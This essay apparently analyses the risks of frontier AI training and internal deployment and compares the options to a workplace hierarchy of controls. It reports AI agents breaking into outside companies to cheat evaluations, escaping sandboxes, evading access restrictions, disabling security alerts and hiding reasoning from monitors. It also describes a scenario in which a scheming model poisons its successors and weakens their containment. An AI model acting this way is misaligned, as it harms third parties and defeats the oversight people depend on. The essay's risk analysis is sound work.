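In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software tools) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its data-processing systems about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,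 reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The agents seem to have been trying to do well on the test. OpenAI acknowledged that they broke in to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Either way, the victim was a real company, not a practice target.

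On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, which the company declined to name. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes the fuller account in the company's October stock-market filing. Four models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests because an outside testing partner had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access. Each session involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in one, an early model changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic notified the affected parties and found no evidence that the models had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

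Other developers have had similar accidents. Meta said in August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a misconfigured test. Google disclosed in September, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. Developers may well have had other incidents that they have not noticed or disclosed.

Not training the models would have prevented the breaches at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but withholding release or limiting which customers got access would have prevented neither, because the harm came from tests inside the company. The developers also had less drastic ways to prevent the breaches. Anthropic only needed to isolate its tests as the models' instructions described, which would have taken very few resources.

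OpenAI's case is harder because its agents escaped an environment meant to contain them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites the breach as one reason for stronger safeguards. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company tightened its sandboxes (the closed environments in which it runs models), network access and permissions across its research systems. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI concluded sandboxes alone cannot contain highly capable models. A model in training still got limited internet access that September, so the new isolation was incomplete.

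Going by Anthropic's numbers, breaches of this kind seem to be rare per run, so they are hard to rule out by testing. If a model fails seriously once in every 50,000 runs, testers need about 150,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. A company that deploys the model internally may run it on a similar number of real tasks. OpenAI's researchers spend around $600 a day on AI use, and some spend more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

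### What changes when staff give the model real work

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as three stages with different protections. During research, the company relies heavily on sandboxes. ITHome reports that once the company deploys a model internally, employees can let it use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. A model needs some of this access to do much useful work, but a sandbox offers less protection once staff have granted it.

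OpenAI therefore relies more at this stage on alignment tests and on live monitoring, which is meant to catch a model that gets around security limits or sends sensitive information to an unauthorised destination. The company has also built a system that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast enough to interrupt a long attack if somebody notices it and gives the order.

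An earlier case shows why OpenAI needs more than pre-deployment tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model. In one case, according to IT Brief New Zealand, staff had told the model to report its results only in Slack. The model instead spent about an hour getting past restrictions on outside access, then posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, following a benchmark's public instructions. Earlier models had failed to get past the restrictions and had given up on that part of the task.

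Nobody seems to have suffered much from that post. But a restriction that had worked on earlier models failed on this one because it was more persistent. Storing the model after testing, without using it, would have avoided the incident, but the developer would have learned less about the model's behaviour. Letting a few closely watched staff use a model that has passed its tests seems a reasonable compromise, unless its worst failures would be irreversible.

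More recent failures look similar. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, mentions an agent that was told not to send Slack messages and disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too. The mistake removed one of the warnings that staff would need to catch the next failure. OpenAI says that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. Anthropic concedes in its filing that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal deployment.

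ITPro reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Even if the state proves all 80, the count is a poor measure of the danger of internal deployment without a breakdown by stage and severity.

### Apollo's scenarios

The incidents so far have been limited, and the larger worry is what a much more capable model could do with the same access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes two main scenarios in which a company deploys advanced models internally without proper controls and either humans lose control of a model or the company gathers too much power. Both can involve AI research that speeds itself up while outsiders see little of it.

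The loss-of-control scenario runs as follows:

1. A company trains a model that schemes, which Stix and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals.
2. The company doesn't notice, and uses the model to automate its AI research. It may even replace some of its safety researchers with the model.
3. The model uses the access and computing resources that come with this work to pursue its own goals, while staff fail to detect or control it.

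A model in this position could also corrupt its successors. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, suggests that it might poison their training data or leave weaknesses in the sandboxes, so that the next generation could escape more easily.

The second step has partly happened already, since Anthropic says its models increasingly perform research, including safety research. The first step is the main point of disagreement. Anthropic says in its filing that models, including its own, have tried to interfere with the systems that grade or oversee them, and that AI systems assigned to assess other models have misbehaved too. The unnamed sources in Mills described models that hid their reasoning from monitors. These reports are evidence that models will sometimes deceive people to complete a task or get a better score, but much weaker evidence that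 any model has a lasting goal of its own and works towards it across many tasks, as the scenario requires.

Most of the known failures can be explained by models trying to complete their tasks, without any scheming. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test, and the model that posted to GitHub was finishing an assignment. But a model that schemed successfully would leave few visible incidents, so the absence of such incidents doesn't rule out scheming.

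Apollo is now looking for better evidence. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other outside assessors on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi. The claims it will assess include that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. If Apollo finds no attempted subversion, that would be reassuring about the models and records it examined, but less so about later models.

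In the power scenario, the model may work as its owners intend. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. A company that automates their work gets better models sooner, uses those to do more research, and pulls further ahead of its competitors. It then has less reason to sell its best models, because customers could help rivals catch up. Stix and colleagues warn that the resulting build-up of power could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly, before governments understand what is happening.

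Alignment tests can't prevent a company from using an unreleased model to gain power, because a perfectly obedient model would serve that aim very well. Outsiders need to know which models the company has and how it uses them. Withholding release can make such a power grab more likely, because the public and most of government would have no direct experience of the strongest models. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies share information about internal models with selected government agencies. They also found that the wording of many existing and proposed laws could already cover internal use.

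A modest gap between internal and public models already exists. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a chart from METR's review of Anthropic to compare the company's internal and public models between late February and late September 2026. The internal models averaged about five points higher on a capability index. The chart dates each internal model from when most of Anthropic's employees could use it, so the comparison concerns models in wide internal use.

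The power scenario depends mainly on a company's lead over its competitors rather than over the public. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That makes it unlikely that one company could dominate the others today. A few months' lead would be a much larger advantage if AI research became several times faster.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development work. The company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share at under 1% in February and disclosed that Anthropic had used its own models to rate the work. The increase is large even if those ratings are somewhat generous. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that a critic of the company cited the 26% figure against it.

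But Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. The real effect could be smaller, because people still supervise what Claude leads, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

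Anthropic invited METR researchers to examine internal data and interview staff, and in November the researchers estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. They attributed much of the increase to help from AI. If other factors, such as more computing power, account for the rest, AI alone has less than doubled the pace.

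Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model it released in September, reports no sustained doubling in pace. This is compatible with METR's estimate if the pace doubled only recently, or if it doubled for well-specified tasks but not for research as a whole. METR's estimate deserves somewhat more weight because it comes from outside the company, though METR relied on Anthropic for the data.

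None of this is a runaway process. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says that models can't yet build their successors without human help but might be able to "in the near future". Doubling the pace of AI progress is still a serious problem for safety work. If a new monitoring method takes six months to develop, models will advance as much in that time as they used to in a year.

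### Choices between storing a model and using it for everything

A developer that has trained and tested a worrying model has several choices short of full internal deployment.

| Choice | What staff may do with the model after testing | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stored unused | Nothing | Theft of the weights |
| Safety work only | Study it, or use it for alignment and security research | The model undermines the safety work |
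| Wait before capabilities research | Other work at once, and research on more capable models later | Harm from other uses, and from all uses after the wait |
| Monitored internal deployment | Most kinds of work, after checks | Failures that the tests and monitors miss |

Storing the model unused eliminates the risk from internal use. It also gives up nearly everything the company trained the model for, so commercial pressure to use it will be strong.

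A capable model could find security flaws or help staff understand other models, so using it only for safety work is probably a sensible next step if it is well behaved. If the model is scheming, however, safety research may be the worst work to give it. Anthropic warns in its filing that misaligned behaviour in internal use could compromise safety research and make it harder to tell whether models are operating as intended. Good monitoring may catch errors that a model introduces into ordinary software, but errors in the monitoring itself may hide many later problems. People or independent models should check the model's results, and it should have no control over the tests of its own successor.

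Anthropic's 14-day wait before capabilities research is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended in the same essay, though he said the company might lengthen it over time. He argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

How much a wait slows progress depends on how long each generation takes. The table assumes that each model must help build the next and that no one works on the next one during the wait.

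| Research time per generation | Added by a 14-day wait | Added by a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8% | 50% |
| 60 days | 23% | 150% |
| 14 days | 100% | 643% |

At roughly today's pace of research, a 14-day wait makes little difference. The wait would matter most if research became so fast that a company could produce a new generation every few weeks, which is the situation Amodei wants to prevent. These percentages also overstate the effect, because the previous model can continue the research while the new one is held back. As long as the wait is voluntary, Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which projects count as capabilities research.

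The wait could also give staff time to study the model before it influences its successor. Two weeks is enough to find a failure that happens every day, but may not be enough to find the rare failures that OpenAI says require prolonged observation. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has separately delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Such a delay protects more than the 14-day rule does because it also limits other uses.

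OpenAI relies more on evidence than on a fixed waiting period. It is introducing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ITHome reports that these require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and that OpenAI expects them to slow releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whatever the plans for deployment. Evidence is a better basis for the decision than a number of days, provided that someone outside the team waiting to use the model judges the evidence. A company could sensibly require both a safety case and a minimum wait.

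### Is an internal model safer than a released one?

The testing breaches prove that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, as the Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. But an unsafe internal model can still be much safer than a released one, so a developer can't judge from the remark whether withholding release is worthwhile.

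Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous in the data centre where it helps build its successor. He compares keeping it inside to leaving a dog that is too dangerous for the park at home with a baby. He would forbid a company to use a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. Brinton proposes a similar rule without the fixed period.

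Patel is right about misalignment. A model that schemes has better opportunities inside the company than as a chatbot, because internal users give it access to code, computers and the training of other models. If Anthropic or OpenAI withholds a model because staff can't control it, using that model for AI research keeps most of the danger and adds a new way for the danger to spread.

His argument is much weaker for misuse. Suppose a model reliably follows instructions and would help anyone make a biological weapon if asked. Releasing it without safeguards would make that help available to millions of strangers, while internal deployment makes it available to employees, a far smaller group whom the company has hired and can identify. An employee could still misuse it, particularly since internal versions may lack some of the filters that customers face, so Stix and colleagues recommend tiers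 of internal access.

Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch a user building a weapon can't be trusted to catch rogue agents either. This objection has some merit, but the two tasks differ. A hostile customer can disguise one short request, whereas a company can record everything its internal agents do over weeks and compare it with what staff asked for. However, an internal agent may have enough access to interfere with the monitoring.

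The 90-day rule would help because millions of users would find failures that a company's own staff had missed, and governments would see what the strongest models can do. Patel accepts that the public version could have safeguards and refuse to do advanced AI research, as long as the public gets something like Fable before the company uses Mythos to build the next model. But the public would then be testing a filtered version in ordinary conversations and software projects. Its good behaviour there would be limited evidence of how the unfiltered version would behave with access to the company's training systems.

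A developer's reason for withholding a model should therefore determine how it uses the model internally. If it is worried about misuse by outsiders, careful internal deployment can keep much of the benefit at a fairly low risk. If its staff can't predict or control what the model does, the company should at most study it in isolation, and its own AI research should be among the last places it allows the model to work.

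## What does not training prevent that the other options do not?

A model that is never trained can't cause harm through any of the six pathways, because nothing exists that could escape, be stolen or reach a user. The other options take effect only once training is under way or finished, so they can't prevent harm during the run. Even a model that goes straight into offline storage after training has already acted through tools during reinforcement learning, and staff have probably tested it.

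Developers also know less about a model during training than they do later. OpenAI says that a model's alignment is less certain at this stage, so the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. If those fail, there may be little else to stop the model from doing harm.

### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet from an environment the company had meant to keep offline. It contacted another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the internet access to a configuration error and reports that OpenAI said it had contained the incident.

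Contacting a chatbot is a small harm, but the options that apply after training could not have prevented it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the system as an internal research model. It had no customers, so withholding release or restricting access would have made no difference. Planning to store the model unused after training would not have helped either. OpenAI could have prevented the escape only by not running this training or by isolating the model better.

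The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It restarted training on 1 October, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. Frontier training has been offline since then, and models practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. Business Standard reports that OpenAI will keep the internet blocked until it feels it has adequate safeguards, so the company decides what counts as adequate.

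OpenAI had already removed many of its training systems' outside connections after the Hugging Face breach, though it kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. It had strong reason to look for gaps and still missed one, which is fairly strong evidence that a developer can't assume its isolation works. The risk of a training run today is probably lower than this case suggests, however, because offline training removes the most obvious way out.

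Some of that risk remains. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

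### Four decisions that people call "not training"

A developer that says it isn't training a model could mean that it has not started pretraining, that it has skipped the reinforcement learning stage, that it has stopped partway, or that it has deleted the finished model. What still exists afterward differs greatly between these cases.

| Decision | What exists afterwards | Pathways that remain for that model |
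|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | Plans, data and code | None |
| Pretraining without reinforcement learning | The weights of a rough but possibly very capable model | Theft, plus testing and use if anyone runs it |
| Stopping midway | Saved copies of a partly trained model | Theft, plus testing and use if anyone runs it; the run may already have done harm |
| Deleting a finished model | Research records and whatever the model produced | None from then on, if every copy is gone; training, testing, use or theft may already have done harm |

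Skipping the reinforcement learning stage greatly reduces the chance of harm during the training run, because a model in pretraining only predicts data and has no tools to act with. But its weights may contain abilities that nobody has drawn out yet, as GPT-4's did, and a thief with enough skill and computing power could do the later training. The thief would also get a model that nobody had trained to refuse requests.

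Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was keeping its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. A developer can therefore hold back its largest reinforcement learning runs, at least temporarily, without stopping everything else.

Stopping training midway makes sense if tests on saved copies show dangerous abilities earlier than the developer expected. How much this prevents depends on when the developer stops. During pretraining, the model has not yet been given tools, but late in reinforcement learning it is nearly finished. The developer can also restart from the latest saved copy at any time, so stopping without deleting the copies only pauses training.

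Deleting the model is firmer, but the company still has any software the model wrote and any research it did. If staff have already used distillation to train a smaller model on its answers, the company also keeps some of its abilities.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a serious escape is 1% during training and 1% during testing, and that the chance of someone stealing the weights is 1% each year. If the developer trains the model, tests it and stores it for three years, the chance that at least one of these happens is about 4.9%. If it deletes the model after three months, the chance is about 2.2%. Deletion removes a little over half of the risk, and the developer can avoid the rest only by not training the model. The calculation treats the events as independent and equally bad, although a permanent theft could be far worse than a brief escape.

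### What Anthropic's postponement stops, and what continues

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is the best recent example of a developer leaving a frontier model untrained, though only temporarily. Under the original plan, the model's weights would have existed from November. Until the run begins, in January at the earliest, there are no weights for an intruder to copy or staff to deploy, and no model that could escape from a training environment. The delay blocks all six pathways for this model while it lasts.

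Anthropic has delayed training its latest AI model but still intends to train it. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Much other work continues during the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale internal research will let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. If that research recovered two of the six weeks, for example, the finished model would arrive four weeks late. Anthropic also still sells its existing models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released three weeks before the announcement. The frontier model whose full internal deployment it has delayed already exists, so that model could still be stolen, tested or used internally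 to some extent.

The work staff do during the delay may matter more than how long it lasts. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to safety and security projects, and is now moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports that the company is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments. It is also assessing whether major algorithmic advances are safe, and whether staff can monitor the resulting models, before using those advances in training. If this work succeeds, the eventual run will be less dangerous than the one planned for November.

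Deciding against the training run would need a different kind of commitment. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks the company would notice if that were true. This is a good objection, because a company can sincerely promise to stop and still never conclude that it should. To make the promise meaningful, Anthropic would have to say in advance what evidence would lead it to cancel a run.

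Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had a related complaint about the summer's temporary slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought companies should use the extra time to introduce serious preventative controls, which he said still seemed to be missing. Anthropic's security work since then partly addresses the lack of controls, but his complaint about pacing still stands because the company sets the dates and judges its own progress.

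### What is left when a developer doesn't train a model

The developer's existing models remain, with all their pathways to harm still open. Staff can also improve these models by giving them more reinforcement learning, connecting them to better tools or letting them work longer on each problem. A company that skips its next pretraining run but keeps improving its current model may reach some of the dangerous abilities the new model would have had, though probably more slowly.

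For this reason, committing to avoid a level of capability is more useful than committing to skip one training run. Amodei's proposed legislation takes this approach, with ABC News quoting his call for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve correspondingly. Such a rule would cover both new models and old ones that reach the threshold through further training.

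Deciding not to train a frontier model also doesn't remove research knowledge. Researchers can still test new methods on small models, and the methods that work will make a later large run more efficient. Rival developers can use whatever becomes public.

A developer that delays training can't save up unused hours on its chips, but it keeps the chips and usually goes on buying more. If its total computing power doubles every year, a run of the originally planned length could use about 8% more computing power after a six-week delay, 41% more after six months, and twice as much after a year. The next model may then be a bigger jump from the previous one, and staff will have had no experience with anything in between. This is a disadvantage of long pauses, but only a very weak objection to a six-week delay.

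The chips are unlikely to sit idle, because the company can use them to serve customers or train something else. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some new models and would now use the time and computing power for their later training, in which case the delay would be part of a normal cycle. Another commenter replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a public deception. Neither had evidence, but an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's computing records could easily check what the chips were doing in November and December.

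The developer will also be under pressure to resume. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Altman said on a podcast in July that companies might have to pace development so that society could prepare for new capabilities, but OpenAI's pause that September lasted less than two weeks.

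Money adds to the pressure. OpenAI said in August that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market filing that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, so it now has many more shareholders who expect new products.

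Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this is only weak evidence that those shareholders didn't mind it. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. Shareholders might also react quite differently to a cancelled model.

The pressure to go ahead with a model probably grows during development. Before pretraining, a company that forgoes the run can still spend the budget on something else. After pretraining, it has already paid for the most expensive stage, and the model needs comparatively little more work before it can earn money. A company that doubts it could resist that pressure has a good reason to decide before the run starts, even though it will know less about the model then.

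### What forgoing the model costs

The most obvious loss from not training a model is the good it would have done. Amodei expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction. Withholding release also keeps most of these benefits from the public, but the company can still use the model for its own research or share it with a few partners.

Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". For about the last two of those months, selected partners used the model to find and fix thousands of security flaws. If Anthropic had never trained Mythos, it would have given up at least as much of its lead, and the partners would have had to look for those flaws with weaker tools.

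Not training a model also prevents safety researchers from studying it. Some failures appear only in more capable models, as when an OpenAI model worked for an hour to get past restrictions that had stopped earlier ones. The loss is modest in the short run, because researchers are still finding serious problems in the models and monitoring systems they already have. It would be much larger if one developer stopped training for years while others continued, because its researchers would be studying models far weaker than the ones in use.

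A badly designed stop can also delay safety work on existing models. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August a significant number of workloads were still waiting for upgraded environments, and that the company was moving safety and alignment work first. That order was sensible, but a developer that plans to forgo a run can avoid most of the delay by stopping only that run and continuing research on its current models.

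The last major benefit lost by not training a model is its help with defence. Amodei argues that well-made AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. OpenAI's autumn pause provides some support for this. The company had teams of its own agents look for weaknesses in its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws, which it then fixed. One was in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses, and could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions.

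OpenAI already had those agents, however, so it would still have made these discoveries without training its next model. The defensive value of a new model depends largely on what attackers will have. Flaws are already found faster than they are patched, so if nobody builds a stronger model, defenders can keep working through the ones that current models find. But if a rival builds a model as capable as the one that was not trained, and attackers get hold of it, defenders will lack a tool they badly need.

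## Does not training count as elimination in the hierarchy of controls?

Workplace safety guidance puts elimination at the top of the hierarchy of controls. If not training a dangerous model counts as elimination, a developer that uses this ranking should consider that option before withholding the model or restricting access to it. The comparison works fairly well for the developer's own model, but less well for the risk to the public, because other developers can create the same hazard.

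### The five levels in a factory

CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a US workplace safety guide, lists five levels of control in order of general effectiveness. Suppose a factory prints its plastic boxes with a solvent-based ink that gives off harmful vapour.

| Level | What the employer does | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard at its source | Moulds the brand name into the plastic, so the boxes need no ink |
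| Substitution | Uses something safer | Switches to a plant-based ink |
| Engineering controls | Keeps the hazard away from people by physical means | Encloses the press and extracts the vapour |
| Administrative controls | Changes how people work | Trains the printers, rotates their jobs and limits who may enter the press room |
| Protective equipment | Protects each exposed worker | Issues respirators |

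ISO 45001, the international standard for managing health and safety at work, uses the same five levels. British law instead lists nine principles, in Schedule 1 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999*. They begin with "avoiding risks" and end with giving employees appropriate instructions. Replacing the dangerous with the less dangerous comes sixth. Leathley, in *Understanding the hierarchy of control*, says the list is not really a hierarchy, although it provides a basis for one. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells its inspectors in *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* that it is good practice to apply the principles as a hierarchy. Designers should aim to eliminate a hazard before trying to control it, and to control it before handing out protective equipment.

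### Why elimination comes first

The higher levels depend less on people doing the right thing every time. CDC says the top three work "without significant human interaction", and WorkSafe Victoria, an Australian state regulator, says in *Control the hazards and risks* that altering a risk doesn't rely on people "performing actions perfectly". If 50 print workers each work 200 shifts a year and wear their respirators correctly on 99% of shifts, the factory still has about 100 unprotected shifts a year. Removing the ink from the factory would end that exposure without relying on anyone to remember a respirator.

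There is less evidence for the ranking than its wide use might suggest. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022), a systematic review by Johnny Dyreborg and colleagues, found moderate to strong effects from programmes that combined several measures across an organisation, particularly when they included engineering controls. This gives some support to ranking engineering controls above training and reminders, but the review did not test all five levels against each other. The case for elimination is mainly logical. A hazard that doesn't exist can't injure anyone, although a new one that the employer introduces in its place could.

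### "What you don't have, can't leak"

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, applied similar reasoning to whole chemical plants. In 1974, flammable cyclohexane escaped from a plant in Flixborough, England, and exploded, killing 28 people. In a 1978 article, *What you don't have, can't leak*, Kletz argued that designers should avoid keeping large stocks of dangerous material, not just add equipment to contain them. This approach became known as inherently safer design. Its main methods are to use less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, handle it under milder conditions, and make the plant simpler so that fewer things can go wrong.

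Kletz's maxim applies almost literally to a model's weights, and it also helps in choosing how to withhold a model. Kletz later pointed out that the gas that escaped at Bhopal in 1984 was an intermediate that was convenient, but not necessary, to store. A withheld model that a company keeps for years in case it becomes useful is a similar kind of stock. Deleting the model follows Kletz's advice, and keeping fewer copies partly follows it.

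HSE says designers can reduce risk most during the design stage, which starts with choosing the basic concept. CDC says elimination may be the simplest and cheapest option at this stage, but can be very difficult to fit into an existing process. For a frontier model, the equivalent stage is before pretraining.

### How well does each option match a level?

| Option | Closest level | Main problem with the match |
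|---|---|---|
| Forgoing training | Elimination | Other developers can create the same hazard, and the developer gives up its product |
| Training a narrower model | Substitution | The narrower model may keep some of the dangerous abilities |
| Withholding release | Isolation | Staff still work with the model, and a thief can copy it |
| Filters | Engineering controls | Users deliberately try to get past them |
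| Access rules | Administrative controls | They may protect the public better than filters do, despite their lower rank |

A decision not to train a model eliminates only the hazard that the company would have added, because the public is still exposed to other developers' models. By contrast, if the box factory stops using solvent, its printers are safe from the vapour whatever other factories do, because they don't work in those factories.

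One developer's restraint could also increase the risk elsewhere, for example if its customers move to a less careful competitor. Under an HSE rule for a similar problem, an employer whose new ventilation pumps fumes from the workshop into the street must subtract the added risk to the public from the benefit to its workers. In the same way, a developer should subtract any risk that its decision shifts to others. But a model that a competitor would have trained anyway only limits how much safer the decision makes the public, and is not a harm caused by the decision.

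A developer that forgoes training also gives up its product, which seldom happens when a workplace eliminates a hazard. The factory can remove the ink and still sell boxes. But a frontier model's dangerous ability is often the one customers want, since finding a flaw in software helps both those who want to fix it and those who want to exploit it. Deciding not to manufacture a dangerous chemical is therefore a better comparison than ceasing to use one.

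A developer that trains a narrower model as a substitute can keep part of its product, if it can leave out the dangerous abilities without losing most of the useful ones. CDC warns employers to compare a substitute's new risks with the original ones. For a model, this means checking what it can do, whatever its intended purpose.

It also matters whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has only learned not to use it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that attackers can easily restore "unlearned" abilities, so unlearning is more like containing a hazard than replacing it with something safer.

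Withholding a model from release is similar to isolation, because it puts a barrier between the model and the public. WorkSafe Victoria's *The hierarchy of control* lists isolation alongside substitution and engineering controls, and gives the example of concrete barriers that separate pedestrians from moving vehicles. None of the CDC's five levels is specifically for isolation, so isolation would count there as an engineering control.

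Withholding a model is like putting a barrier around a forklift, which protects pedestrians but not the driver. Staff who test or use the model are in the driver's position. In the testing breaches of 2026, models got through the barrier. Theft is even harder to fit into the comparison, because a thief can copy the model, creating an identical hazard outside the barrier while the original stays inside. Offline storage is therefore isolation, or close to it, but withholding a model from customers while thousands of employees use it on connected systems is much weaker.

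CDC says the best engineering controls are part of the original design, block the hazard before it reaches anyone, need little action from users and prevent users from interfering with them. A filter on a hosted model meets these criteria fairly well, because ordinary users don't have to do anything and can't switch it off. But unlike a physical hazard such as solvent vapour, skilled users can deliberately search for ways around the control, in this case jailbreaks.

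The usual reason for ranking engineering controls above administrative ones is weaker for AI models. In a factory, administrative controls fail mainly because people forget or take shortcuts. But a filter on an AI model has to withstand people who are trying to defeat it, and one published jailbreak may work for all of them.

The CDC classes limits on who may enter a dangerous area as administrative controls, so a list of approved customers belongs on the same level. Such a list depends on staff vetting applicants properly and customers protecting their accounts. Still, a short list can be safer than a filter on a model open to millions of people, which is probably why Mythos 5 returned before the more heavily filtered Fable 5 in June 2026. Short lists can also fail, as in the reported leak of Mythos Preview.

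The workplace order is therefore a poor guide to choosing between filters and access rules. A developer should compare how often each fails in practice, and will usually want both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists its examples of risk-mitigation practices alphabetically, without ranking them, and concludes that layers of flawed measures can protect much better than one measure alone.

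The lowest level, protective equipment, roughly corresponds to measures potential victims take themselves, such as installing software patches. These are a useful last layer, but most of the work falls on people who had no say in whether the model was built.

### Must a developer consider not training first?

A developer might accept that not training a model counts as elimination but deny that it has to consider that option. It could argue that the hierarchy ranks ways of doing an activity that a company has already chosen, and that whether to do the activity at all is a business decision.

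Much official guidance fits this view. NFCC's *Hierarchy of control*, written for British fire services, describes elimination as redesigning the task to remove the hazard. HSE's *Management of health and safety at work* (2000) gives "do the work in a different way" as its example of avoiding a risk altogether. In both cases the work still gets done. Kletz's designers also went on making chemicals, with smaller stocks of the dangerous ones. Hospitals need staff at night to care for patients, and NIOSH accepts that some hazards, such as shift work, may be impossible to eliminate, so employers have to manage them at the lower levels of the hierarchy.

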